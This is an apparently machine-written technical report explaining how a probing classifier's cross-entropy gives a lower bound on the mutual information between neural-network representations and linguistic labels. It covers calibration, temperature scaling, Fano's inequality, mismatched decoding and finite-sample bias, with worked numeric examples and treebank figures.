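# Probe cross-entropy as a lower bound on mutual information

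## Probes, labels and the information measures behind them

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a neural network's activations. Researchers use probes to find out what information the activations carry, such as whether a language model's vector for a word contains the word's part of speech. The probe's cross-entropy, which is its average log loss on new examples, gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the property. Interpreting that bound correctly requires several quantities from information theory, the field Shannon founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

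### Representations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a vector of numbers called activations. The representation R is this vector at a chosen layer, computed for an input or, in a language model, for a single token (a word or part of one). The label T is the property that the probe predicts, and it takes one of K values. Given a representation r, a probe q assigns a probability q(t | r) to each label value t.

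The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the representation by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and passes the K resulting scores through the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$q(\cdot \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wr + b)$$

Many researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers. Either way, training adjusts only the probe's parameters and keeps the network under study frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points at once without influencing the model.

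Part-of-speech tagging is the standard probing task. The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". BERT, a language model from 2018, computes a vector for each word that depends on the whole sentence, so the two occurrences of "love" get different vectors. To probe BERT, a researcher runs the sentences of a treebank (a corpus in which linguists have tagged every word) through the model and trains a classifier to predict each word's tag from its vector. If the vectors depended on spelling alone, they would be the same for both occurrences of "love", and no probe could distinguish the noun from the verb.

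Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to work from 2015 on word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing representations.

### What accuracy left open

Most early studies reported accuracy, the share of labels that the probe gets right. Belinkov points out that researchers took a good score as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of the information, often without defining these words. Accuracy also has no built-in scale for judging whether a score such as 87.8%, his example, is high or low.

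In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained MLP probes on LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sentence word by word. Some of the LSTMs had been trained on translation or language modelling, and one was untrained, with random weights. When the probes used all the labelled data, those on the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained network for part of speech, and within 8 points for a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags. With only 1% of the data, they did worse than the probes on every trained network, and worse even than giving each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's vectors still preserved the identity of neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples could memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. A further test supported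 this explanation, as probes recovered neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task itself. To measure memorisation directly, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in all contexts, so that a probe could succeed only by learning each word's tag. With vectors from the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and an MLP reached 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. The MLP could therefore memorise much more than the linear probe, although the two scored almost the same on the real tags.

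In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that measuring how much a representation reveals about a label means estimating the mutual information between the two. They also argued that learning the task is the same as finding the information, and therefore concluded that the best-performing probe is the one to use. Belinkov also describes probing in terms of mutual information. This interpretation has become common enough that *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025), a paper on a different subject, includes it in its definition of a probing classifier.

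The proposal replaces a vague question with an exact one, but the exact question is narrower than what some users of probes had in mind. Mutual information concerns what someone could in principle predict from the activations. Whether the network uses that information is a causal question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

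### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures how surprising an outcome is by its probability alone. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3 bits. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Most deep-learning software computes losses in nats, but this report uses bits from here on, so a loss copied from a training log needs to be converted first.

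The entropy of the label is the average surprise over its K values:

$$H(T) = -\sum_{t} p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

The label's entropy is the average uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation. It is zero when the label is always the same and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K values are equally likely. The English treebank that Pimentel and colleagues used has 16 tags, so the maximum is 4 bits. The actual entropy is 3.61 bits because some tags are far more frequent than others.

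Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once the representation is known:

$$H(T \mid R) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[-\sum_{t} p(t \mid r)\,\log_2 p(t \mid r)\Big]$$

The expectation weights each representation by how often it occurs. This averaging matters because a single representation can make the label more uncertain. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) gives the example of a variable that takes one value 99% of the time and has an entropy of 0.08 bits. One observation may change those odds to 50/50, which raises the entropy to 1 bit, but averaged over all observations, uncertainty never rises above its original level.

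Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero exactly when the label and representation are independent, and it reaches its maximum, the label's entropy H(T), when the representation determines the label.

By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;R) for any Z computed from R alone. This theorem comes up constantly in the probing literature.

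By the data processing inequality, processing can discard information about the label but never create it. Probe accuracy can still rise with depth. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, Alain and Bengio's linear probes misclassified 99% of images when given the raw pixels and 31% when given the output of the last block of layers. The last block cannot contain more information about the category than the pixels do. Accuracy rose because the categories had become easier for a linear classifier to separate.

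In a language model, the inequality applies to a layer as a whole, not to each word's vector separately. A word's vector at a deeper layer is also computed from the vectors of the surrounding words, so it may well contain more information about the word's tag than the same word's vector in the previous layer.

### Cross-entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

All these quantities refer to the true distribution p, which, as Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, stress, nobody has in practice. What a researcher does have is a probe, with its own probabilities q(t | r). Cross-entropy combines the two. Representations and labels occur as the true distribution dictates, but the surprise at each label depends on the probability that the probe gave it:

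$$H_q(T \mid R) = \mathbb{E}_{(r,t)\sim p}\big[-\log_2 q(t \mid r)\big]$$

If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits. The loss rises to 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 6.64 bits at 0.01. Cross-entropy therefore assigns a larger loss to confident mistakes, whereas accuracy counts every mistake the same.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe the same quantity as the length of a message. In their setup, a sender transmits a list of labels to a receiver who already has the representations and the same probe. If the sender uses the probe's probabilities to design the code, the number of bits needed is the sum of −log₂ p over the labels, to within one bit for the whole list, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the label being sent. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p per label.

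The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures what it costs to use the wrong probabilities:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) is the average number of extra bits per label that a sender needs when the code is built for q but the labels follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one. For a probe, p is the true distribution of the label given one representation, and q is the distribution the probe predicts. The average of this divergence over representations equals the probe's cross-entropy minus H(T | R).

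### Three data sets

Cross-entropy under the true distribution is an average over unlimited data, but researchers have only a finite sample, which they divide into three parts. They fit the probe's parameters on the training set, which has n examples. They use the validation set (also called the development set) to choose among candidate probes and to decide when to stop training. They use the test set, which has N examples, only for the final measurement.

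Keeping the training, validation and test sets separate guards against underestimating the loss in two ways. A probe adapts to accidents of its training examples, so its loss on them tends to be too low. When a researcher tries many probes and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score also tends to be too good, because the choice depends partly on luck. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy, and measured it on the test set. For BERT and English part of speech, with 203,762 training words and 24,958 test words, the result was 0.23 bits. This figure is the probe's cross-entropy on the test words, although their table lists it as H(T | R).

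Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy on the development set, which they had also used to decide when to stop training. Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with about 950,000 training words, 40,000 development words and 57,000 test words. They reported test scores instead because they considered them more reliable.

### A feature that is right 90% of the time

We can compute every true value exactly in a small example. Suppose the label is binary and balanced, and the representation is a single binary feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, whichever value the label has. This is the binary symmetric channel from information theory, which flips an input bit with probability δ, here 0.1.

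Before anyone sees the feature, both label values have probability 0.5, so H(T) is 1 bit. After seeing it, an observer who knows the true distribution gives 0.9 to the value that the feature indicates and 0.1 to the other. The remaining uncertainty is the same for both values of the feature:

$$H(T \mid R) = -0.9\,\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\,\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$$

$$I(T;R) \approx 1 - 0.469 = 0.531$$

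A feature that is right 90% of the time thus supplies only a little more than half of the information needed to determine the label. The 10% of cases where it is wrong contribute 0.332 of the 0.469 bits of loss.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* lists several equivalent forms of mutual information. One is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the label's distribution after the feature is observed to its distribution before. Here the feature always moves the label's probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10, so the divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), which is again 0.531.

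The figure depends on this particular pattern of errors, not on the 90% accuracy alone. Suppose the label is again balanced, but the feature has three values. Two of them determine the label and together occur in 80% of cases. The third, "unknown", occurs in the other 20% and leaves both labels equally likely. The best guesser is still right 90% of the time (80% plus half of 20%), but the conditional entropy is only 0.2 bits and the mutual information is 0.8 bits. If instead the label has the same value in 90% of cases and the feature is independent of it, always guessing the common value also gives 90% accuracy, but the mutual information is zero.

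Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, generalize this point for the information estimate computed from a probe's log loss. For a balanced binary label, the estimate is at most 0.9 bits at 90% accuracy, but their lower bound on it falls without limit as the smallest probability the probe gives to a correct label approaches zero.

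## How a probe's cross-entropy bounds mutual information

A three-line proof shows that a probe's cross-entropy exceeds H(T|R) by the expected divergence, which directly implies a lower bound on mutual information.

### Derivation

Start from the definition of cross-entropy and bring in the true probability p(t | r):

$$\begin{aligned}
H_q(T \mid R) &= \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(t \mid r)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log_2 p(t \mid r) + \log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\Big] \\
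&= H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid r)\big)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line rewrites −log₂ q as −log₂ p + log₂(p/q). In the third line, the average of −log₂ p(t | r) is the conditional entropy by definition. For a fixed representation, the average of the log ratio over the labels is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q. Averaging this divergence over all representations gives the gap.

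The gap cannot be negative. Every positive x satisfies ln x ≤ x − 1, so at any representation r

$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_t p(t \mid r)\,\ln\frac{q(t \mid r)}{p(t \mid r)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\Big(\sum_t q(t \mid r) - 1\Big) = 0$$

Chan, in *Information Quantities for Probabilistic Classifiers*, a set of lecture notes, reaches the same result through Jensen's inequality. Since cross-entropy is at least H(T|R), subtracting it from H(T) leaves at most the mutual information:

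$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The right-hand side is the probe bound. It equals the mutual information only if the probe's probabilities match the true probabilities at essentially every representation that occurs.

Barber and Agakov (2003), in *Information Maximization in Noisy Channels*, derived this bound to choose a noisy encoder whose output preserves as much information as possible about its input. They could not compute that information because doing so requires the true probability of each input given the output. They replaced that probability with an arbitrary distribution q, the decoder, and alternated between improving the encoder with the decoder fixed and improving the decoder with the encoder fixed. Probing keeps only the decoder step. The network under study is the frozen encoder, and training the probe raises the bound as far as the probe's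 architecture and training data allow.

Pimentel and colleagues brought the inequality into probing. With their figures for BERT and English part of speech, it gives

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; 3.61 - 0.23 = 3.38 \text{ bits}$$

Leaving aside the sampling error in both figures, BERT's vectors carry at least 94% of the information needed to determine a word's tag. Mutual information cannot exceed H(T) either, so the true value lies between 3.38 and 3.61 bits, and a better probe could add at most 0.23. The same subtraction for other treebanks in the study gives intervals of very different widths:

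| Treebank | Training words | H(T) | Cross-entropy | Probe estimate | Share of H(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 3.23 | 97% |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 3.38 | 94% |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 2.71 | 89% |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 2.41 | 76% |

The Marathi probe was trained on fewer than 3,000 words, so much of its 0.76 bits of cross-entropy may come from the probe's own error rather than from uncertainty that remains once the vectors are known. The lower bound holds in either case.

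*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng et al., 2025) applies the inequality outside probing, to reward models, which predict which of two chatbot responses a person will prefer. The usual training loss for these models is a cross-entropy, so lowering it raises a lower bound on the information that the prompt and the two responses contain about the preference.

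### Conditions on the probe and the data

The proof requires the probe's label probabilities to sum to at most 1 for each input, and the bound is looser if they sum to less than 1. Softmax guarantees a sum of 1, but a classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each label does not. Such a classifier could give every label a probability of 1 on every input. Its loss would then be zero, and the computed bound would be H(T) bits even if the representation were pure noise. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores fixes this. Bounds that use a critic function, which scores pairs of labels and representations, do not need normalised probabilities but are proved differently.

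The probe must also be fixed before its designer sees the test data. In Chan's version of the theorem, the classifier depends only on training data that are independent of the test example. Without this condition, the probe could be a lookup table that stores the tag of every test vector, and its test loss would be zero even if the vectors were random numbers. For the same reason, a researcher who rescales a finished probe's outputs must fit the rescaling without the test set.

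The label's entropy and the probe's cross-entropy must refer to the same population. Suppose a property holds for 1% of the sentences in ordinary text, and a researcher assembles a training set in which it holds for half. The label's entropy is 1 bit in the training set and 0.08 bits in ordinary text. A probe that ignores the representation and always gives the property a probability of 1% has a cross-entropy of 0.08 bits on ordinary text. Subtracting this from the training set's 1 bit would give an estimate of 0.92 bits, even though the probe uses no information from the representation. Using the entropy of ordinary text gives zero. Pimentel and colleagues computed H(T) from tag counts in the same treebanks that supplied the training data for their probes.

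The loss of another model can't replace H(T) either, because cross-entropy overestimates entropy, so a poor model of the label frequencies inflates the result. A model that assigns equal probability to all 16 English tags has a loss of 4 bits. Subtracting the probe's loss of 0.23 bits gives 3.77 bits, which is impossible because it exceeds the tag's entropy. *ML-PWS* (Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde, 2026) reports this error in an estimator for time series. The estimator trains one network to predict a system's output from its input and another to predict the output alone, then subtracts the first network's loss from the second's. In the paper's tests, the estimate exceeded the true information when the second network had a harder distribution to learn.

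They also proved that the average of the model's own predictions is a safe substitute. For a probe, this means averaging q(t | r) over all representations to get a distribution q̄(t), and using the cross-entropy of q̄ in place of H(T). The result is still a lower bound on the mutual information and is never below the ordinary probe bound. It helps when the probe has learned the wrong label frequencies. If a probe always gives 50% probability to the property that holds for 1% of sentences, the ordinary bound is 0.08 − 1 = −0.92 bits, whereas the bound with q̄ is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

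Li and colleagues describe the entropy term as the entropy of the whole data distribution. It stays constant while the reward model learns, so its value doesn't affect their training procedure. But a researcher who wants to report the mutual information in bits has to use the entropy of the label.

The proof works for any q, which Barber and Agakov call an arbitrary distribution. It may come from a linear probe, a large network, a training run that stopped too early, or a hand-written rule. It may also come from a model that works in the opposite direction. *Improved Lower Bounds on Mutual Information Accounting for Nonlinear Signal-Noise Interaction* (2016) starts from an approximate model of which outputs a communication channel produces for each input, and obtains q from it by Bayes' rule. A researcher could do the same with a model of the vectors that accompany each tag. Choi and colleagues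 point out that the remaining layers of the network can serve as the probe, so that training the probe amounts to fine-tuning those layers. The bound on I(T;R) is valid as long as the layers that compute R stay frozen, even if the probe is poorly trained, though poor training makes the gap larger and the bound less informative.

### The label's entropy as a ceiling

The probe bound cannot exceed H(T), which is small for a rare label. For a property that holds in 1% of cases, even a perfect probe on a perfect representation would score only 0.08 bits. A result of 0.06 bits would therefore be about three quarters of the label's entropy, even though it is far smaller than the 3.38 bits for English tags. Dividing the bound by H(T), as in the last column of the table above, makes such results easier to judge.

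When the label's entropy is low, a few bad predictions can also make the estimate negative. Over 10,000 test examples, about 100 of which have the property, the label's entropy totals about 808 bits. If the probe gives the property a probability of one in a million on 41 of those 100, it loses 19.9 bits on each, or 817 bits in total. This loss exceeds the label's entropy, so the estimate is negative even if every other prediction is perfect.

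Some researchers prefer to test on a balanced set, where half the examples have the property, which raises the maximum possible mutual information to 1 bit. This is valid if they also compute H(T) on the balanced set. The result measures information in a population where the property is common, and it can be many times larger than the result for ordinary text.

### Lost information and miscalibration

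Let Z be the probe's output, the list of K probabilities that it computes from R. Then

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; I(T;Z) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The left inequality is the data-processing inequality, since the probe computes Z from R alone. The right one is the probe bound over again, with Z as the representation and a "probe" that returns Z unchanged. The gap therefore has two parts:

$$\text{gap} = \big[I(T;R) - I(T;Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,z\big)\big]$$

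The difference in square brackets is the information that the probe discards between the representation and its output. The expected divergence measures miscalibration, which is the mismatch between the probabilities in z and the label frequencies when the output is z.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits cross-entropy in the same way, into calibration error (the expected divergence above) and refinement error (H(T|Z)). It proves that the refinement error is the lowest loss achievable by passing the classifier's output through a further function. The best such function replaces each output with the true label frequencies among the inputs that receive it. Correcting the output can therefore remove the calibration error, but recovering information that never reached the output requires a different probe.

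A probe can lose some of the 0.8 bits that the three-valued feature carries about its label. Suppose that each of the two values that determine the label occurs in 40% of cases, and that the probe treats the third, "unknown", exactly like the value that indicates label 1. The probe then gives the same output in 60% of cases, and label 1 is correct in five sixths of them. The remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.650 = 0.390 bits, so I(T;Z) is 0.610 bits. Even with perfect calibration, the bound can't exceed this value, which is 0.19 bits below the feature's 0.8, because the output doesn't distinguish the certain cases from the uncertain ones. The probe's accuracy is 90%, the same as that of the best possible guesser, so accuracy doesn't reveal the loss.

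### Overconfidence and negative values

The earlier binary feature, which is right 90% of the time and carries 0.531 bits, can also illustrate miscalibration. Each probe in the following table predicts the label that the feature indicates, with a fixed confidence, so all of them are right 90% of the time.

| Probability given to the indicated label | Cross-entropy (bits) | Probe bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
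| 60% | 0.795 | 0.205 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 0.323 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 99.99% | 1.329 | −0.329 |

Only the probe that assigns 90% confidence is calibrated, and its bound is exact. At 99.9% confidence the bound almost vanishes, because a tenth of the predictions are wrong and each of those has a loss of 9.97 bits. Raising confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% reduces the correct predictions' contribution to the cross-entropy by about 0.001 bits and increases the wrong predictions' contribution by 0.33 bits.

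A negative bound means the probe does worse than always predicting the label frequencies and ignoring the representation. The bound is still valid but useless, since mutual information is never negative. Negative values can appear in careful work. Barber and Agakov compared two decoders for mobile-phone signals over many random trials and left a small number of negative bounds out of their plot for clarity.

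The overconfident probes in the table have lost no information at all. Each gives one output for one value of the feature and another output for the other, so I(T;Z) is 0.531 bits in every row, and the whole gap is miscalibration. Temperature scaling removes it. The method raises the probe's probabilities to a power β and divides by their sum:

$$q_\beta(t \mid r) = \frac{q(t \mid r)^{\beta}}{\sum_{t'} q(t' \mid r)^{\beta}}$$

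A β below 1 makes the probabilities more even, and the "temperature" is 1/β. The probe with 99.9% confidence gives odds of 999 to 1 where the true odds are 9 to 1. Since 999 raised to the power 0.318 is 9, a temperature of 3.14 corrects the odds. The probe with 99.99% confidence needs a temperature of 4.19. After scaling, both probes give 90% to the indicated label, and both bounds return to 0.531 bits.

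In practice, researchers do not know the true odds, so they choose the β that gives the lowest loss on the validation set. Berta and colleagues note that this loss is convex in β, so bisection finds the minimum. Fitting only one parameter carries little risk of overfitting, and the label with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it cannot correct every kind of miscalibration. If a probe is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, no single temperature can fully correct both. A probe that has learned the wrong label frequencies also needs a shift towards the more common label. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling removes all calibration error for a linear classifier when the labels are balanced and the inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread. For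 unbalanced labels, they find that the correction also needs a constant term, so this version suits probes of rare properties.

### Training for a smaller gap

Temperature scaling is applied after a probe has been trained, and Berta and colleagues ask when that training should stop. The usual practice, early stopping, is to measure the loss on the validation set after each epoch (a pass through the training data) and keep the version with the lowest loss. They observed that the calibration error and the refinement error often reach their minima at different times. Once a network separates the labels in its training set almost perfectly, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident. It is then overconfident on new data, so the calibration error rises, although the network may still be getting better at telling the labels apart. The epoch with the lowest validation loss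 is therefore a compromise between the two minima.

Their remedy is to fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the version with the lowest validation loss after scaling. That version may have a higher unscaled loss than the one early stopping would choose, but its outputs contain more information about the label, as far as the scaled loss can measure. Temperature scaling then corrects its confidence. For a probe, this reduces both miscalibration and the information lost between input and output.

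Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier ten times on each of three data sets. Temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping lowered the test loss considerably, and choosing the epoch by the scaled loss lowered it further. The method also helped three other kinds of classifier on most of 65 tabular data sets with at least 10,000 rows each. Results for smaller or easier data sets were noisier, which is a reason for caution with a treebank as small as the Marathi one.

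None of these classifiers was a probe, but the theoretical part of the study covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the same model as a linear probe for a binary label. In one case, with 2,000 training examples, 1,000 dimensions and a best possible error rate of 10%, the calibration error and the refinement error were again smallest at different penalty strengths. Linear probes often have hundreds or thousands of input dimensions, so a researcher who tunes the penalty by the unscaled validation loss can expect a similar compromise between the two errors. Tuning it by the scaled loss takes almost no extra computation.

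### What accuracy guarantees

Fano's inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, also gives a lower bound on mutual information from accuracy alone. This bound follows in a few steps from the probe bound.

Suppose that a probe guesses one of K labels and has an error rate e. Build a second probe from the guesses alone, which gives the guessed label a probability of 1 − e and divides e equally among the other K − 1 labels. When the guess is right, the second probe loses −log₂(1 − e) bits. When the guess is wrong, it loses log₂((K − 1)/e). Its cross-entropy is therefore

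$$(1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e} + e\,\log_2\frac{K-1}{e} = h(e) + e\,\log_2(K-1)$$

where h(e) is the entropy of an event of probability e. Subtracting this from H(T) gives

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - h(e) - e\,\log_2(K-1)$$

Someone who knows the guess still has to learn whether it is right, which takes h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, K − 1 labels remain, and identifying the correct one takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

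For a balanced binary label and 90% accuracy, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits on the mutual information. This bound holds for every probe in the confidence table, including the one whose cross-entropy bound is −0.329 bits. When a probe is badly overconfident, its accuracy can therefore give a tighter bound than its raw cross-entropy. Fano's inequality also gives 0.531 bits for the three-valued feature, where the true value is 0.8 bits. The bound is loose there because accuracy does not distinguish certain predictions from 50/50 guesses.

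With the entropy of the English tags, an accuracy of 97% would guarantee 3.61 − 0.194 − 0.117 = 3.30 bits of mutual information. For the property that holds in 1% of cases, an accuracy of 99% guarantees none, because a probe can achieve it by always answering "no". An accuracy of 99.5% guarantees 0.035 bits, a little under half of the ceiling.

The limits that Choi and colleagues place on the information estimate from a probe's own cross-entropy hold for any number of labels. For an accuracy a, and with ε as the smallest probability that the probe gives to a correct label, they are, in bits,

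$$H(T) - a\,\log_2 K - (1-a)\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;<\; \text{estimate} \;<\; H(T) - (1-a)$$

The upper limit holds because the correct label has a probability below one half whenever the probe ranks another label above it, so each mistake adds more than 1 bit of loss. The lower limit assumes the worst case for both correct and incorrect predictions. With K labels, the probe gives the correct label a probability barely above 1/K when it is right and only ε when it is wrong. For 16 tags, an accuracy of 97% and an ε of 0.001, the estimate can lie between −0.57 and 3.58 bits.

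A probe can come close to the upper limit only if it is almost undecided on the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose the representation completely determines a balanced binary label. A probe is certain and correct on 90% of inputs, and on the rest it assigns 51% probability to the wrong label. Its accuracy is 90%, its cross-entropy is about 0.1 bits, and its information estimate is about 0.9 bits. For the same probe, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.531 bits. Choi and colleagues consider extreme cases unlikely in real data and suspect that accuracy is often a good substitute for the information estimate. Accuracy is the weakest substitute when probes differ in confidence, because changing the temperature changes the estimate a lot without affecting accuracy.

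### A rate that a decoder can achieve

The probe bound is also a rate at which someone could communicate if the receiver could decode only with the probe. This result comes from the theory of mismatched decoding, which studies receivers whose decoding rule does not fit the channel. The survey *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (2020) gives typical reasons for a mismatch: the receiver has a wrong estimate of the channel, or the best rule is too complex for its hardware.

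The theory applies to a probe if we treat the label as the channel's input and the representation as its noisy output. A sender and a receiver agree on a codebook, a list of long sequences of labels in which each label occurs about as often as it does in the population. The sender picks one sequence, and for each label in it, the channel independently draws a representation from those that occur with that label. The receiver scores every sequence in the codebook by multiplying the probe's probabilities q(t | r) along the sequence, and picks the one with the highest score.

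Böcherer (2017), in *Achievable Rates for Probabilistic Shaping*, proves that the receiver can recover the sequence, with an error probability that shrinks towards zero as the sequences get longer, at any rate below

$$\max\big\{0,\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)\big\} \text{ bits per label}$$

A counting argument explains the formula. About 2^(nH(T)) sequences of n labels have the right label frequencies. The correct sequence typically gets a score of about 2^(−nH_q), where H_q is the probe's cross-entropy. The scores of all possible sequences sum to 1, so at most 2^(nH_q) of them can score as high as the correct one. A randomly chosen codebook of fewer than 2^(n(H(T) − H_q)) sequences is therefore unlikely to include a wrong sequence that scores this high. With the English figures and 1,000 tags, about 2^3610 sequences have the right label frequencies and at most 2^230 score as high as the correct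 one, so the codebook can hold almost 2^3380 messages.

*Blind Decoding-Metric Estimation for Probabilistic Shaping via Expectation Maximization* (2018) uses the same formula for a practical receiver and describes the cross-entropy as the uncertainty the error-correcting decoder must still resolve.

Overconfidence does not change such a receiver's decisions, because raising every q(t | r) to the same positive power changes the scores of the sequences but not their order. Böcherer therefore maximizes the rate over all powers, which is the same calculation as choosing the best temperature for a probe. In the example with the 90% feature, the receiver with 99.99% confidence ranks sequences by how many labels disagree with the feature, as the calibrated receiver does. Both can therefore communicate at rates up to 0.531 bits per label, although the raw formula gives zero for the overconfident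 one.

When all labels are equally frequent, this maximum is known as the generalized mutual information. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* reports that better-designed codebooks can sometimes exceed it with the same decoding rule, and that computable upper limits on what a mismatched decoder can achieve have been hard to find. All these rates depend on long sequences, where the codebook rules out most rival sequences. A receiver that has to name the tag of a single word has no codebook, so its success rate is the probe's accuracy.

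## Bias from finite training and test data

The probe bound is the label's true entropy minus a probe's true cross-entropy. Researchers know neither number, so they estimate both from finite samples, which introduces several biases. A bias that lowers the estimate still leaves it below the mutual information, but one that raises it can make pure noise look informative.

### Loss on the training set

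A probe's loss on its training examples tends to be too low, so an information estimate computed from it tends to be too high. With few examples, the error can be as large as the label's entropy. Suppose a researcher generates 700 vectors of 768 random numbers and labels each one by tossing a coin. A linear probe for two labels has 769 free parameters and can separate any labelling of up to 769 such vectors, so training drives its loss towards zero. Subtracting that loss from the label's entropy gives an estimate close to 1 bit, although the vectors carry no information about the coin. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *On the data requirements of probing* that most probing classifiers reach almost perfect accuracy on their training data, so this bias is a practical concern.

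### The cost of fitting d parameters

On new examples, the same overfitting lowers the information estimate instead. Chance patterns in the training sample move the probe's parameters away from their best values, which raises the loss above H(T|R).

For large training sets, standard statistical theory gives the size of this excess. Suppose that some parameter setting θ* reproduces the true probabilities exactly, in which case the model is "well specified". Suppose also that training finds the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, the setting with the lowest training loss. Let L(θ) be the true cross-entropy in nats. Since L has its minimum at θ*, its slope there is zero, and the leading term of the excess is quadratic:

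$$L(\hat\theta) \approx H(T \mid R) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^{\top} J\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*)$$

The matrix J, called the Fisher information, describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. It also determines how precisely the data fix the parameters, because the error θ̂ − θ* has a covariance of about J⁻¹/n. Where the loss rises steeply, the error is small, and the two effects cancel. Each of the d free parameters then adds 1/(2n) on average:

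$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat\theta)\big] - H(T \mid R) \approx \frac{d}{2n} \text{ nats}$$

By the same expansion, the training loss is about d/(2n) nats too low. The training and test losses therefore differ by about d/n, which is the correction Akaike's information criterion adds to a training loss.

A linear probe that predicts 16 tags from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors has 16 × 769 = 12,304 weights and offsets. Adding the same amount to all 16 scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so one tag's 769 numbers are redundant and 15 × 769 = 11,535 free parameters remain. With the 203,762 training words of the English treebank, the excess is

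$$\frac{11{,}535}{2 \times 203{,}762} \approx 0.028 \text{ nats} \approx 0.041 \text{ bits}$$

The following table repeats the calculation for other treebanks that Pimentel and colleagues used, with the number of tags in each. The last column gives the cross-entropy they measured. They used MLPs with dropout, which reduces overfitting, so their measurements are only roughly comparable to the calculated values.

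| Treebank | Training words | Free parameters of a linear probe | d/(2n), in bits | Measured cross-entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 11,535 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| English | 203,762 | 11,535 | 0.041 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 9,228 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 10,766 | 2.6 | 0.76 |

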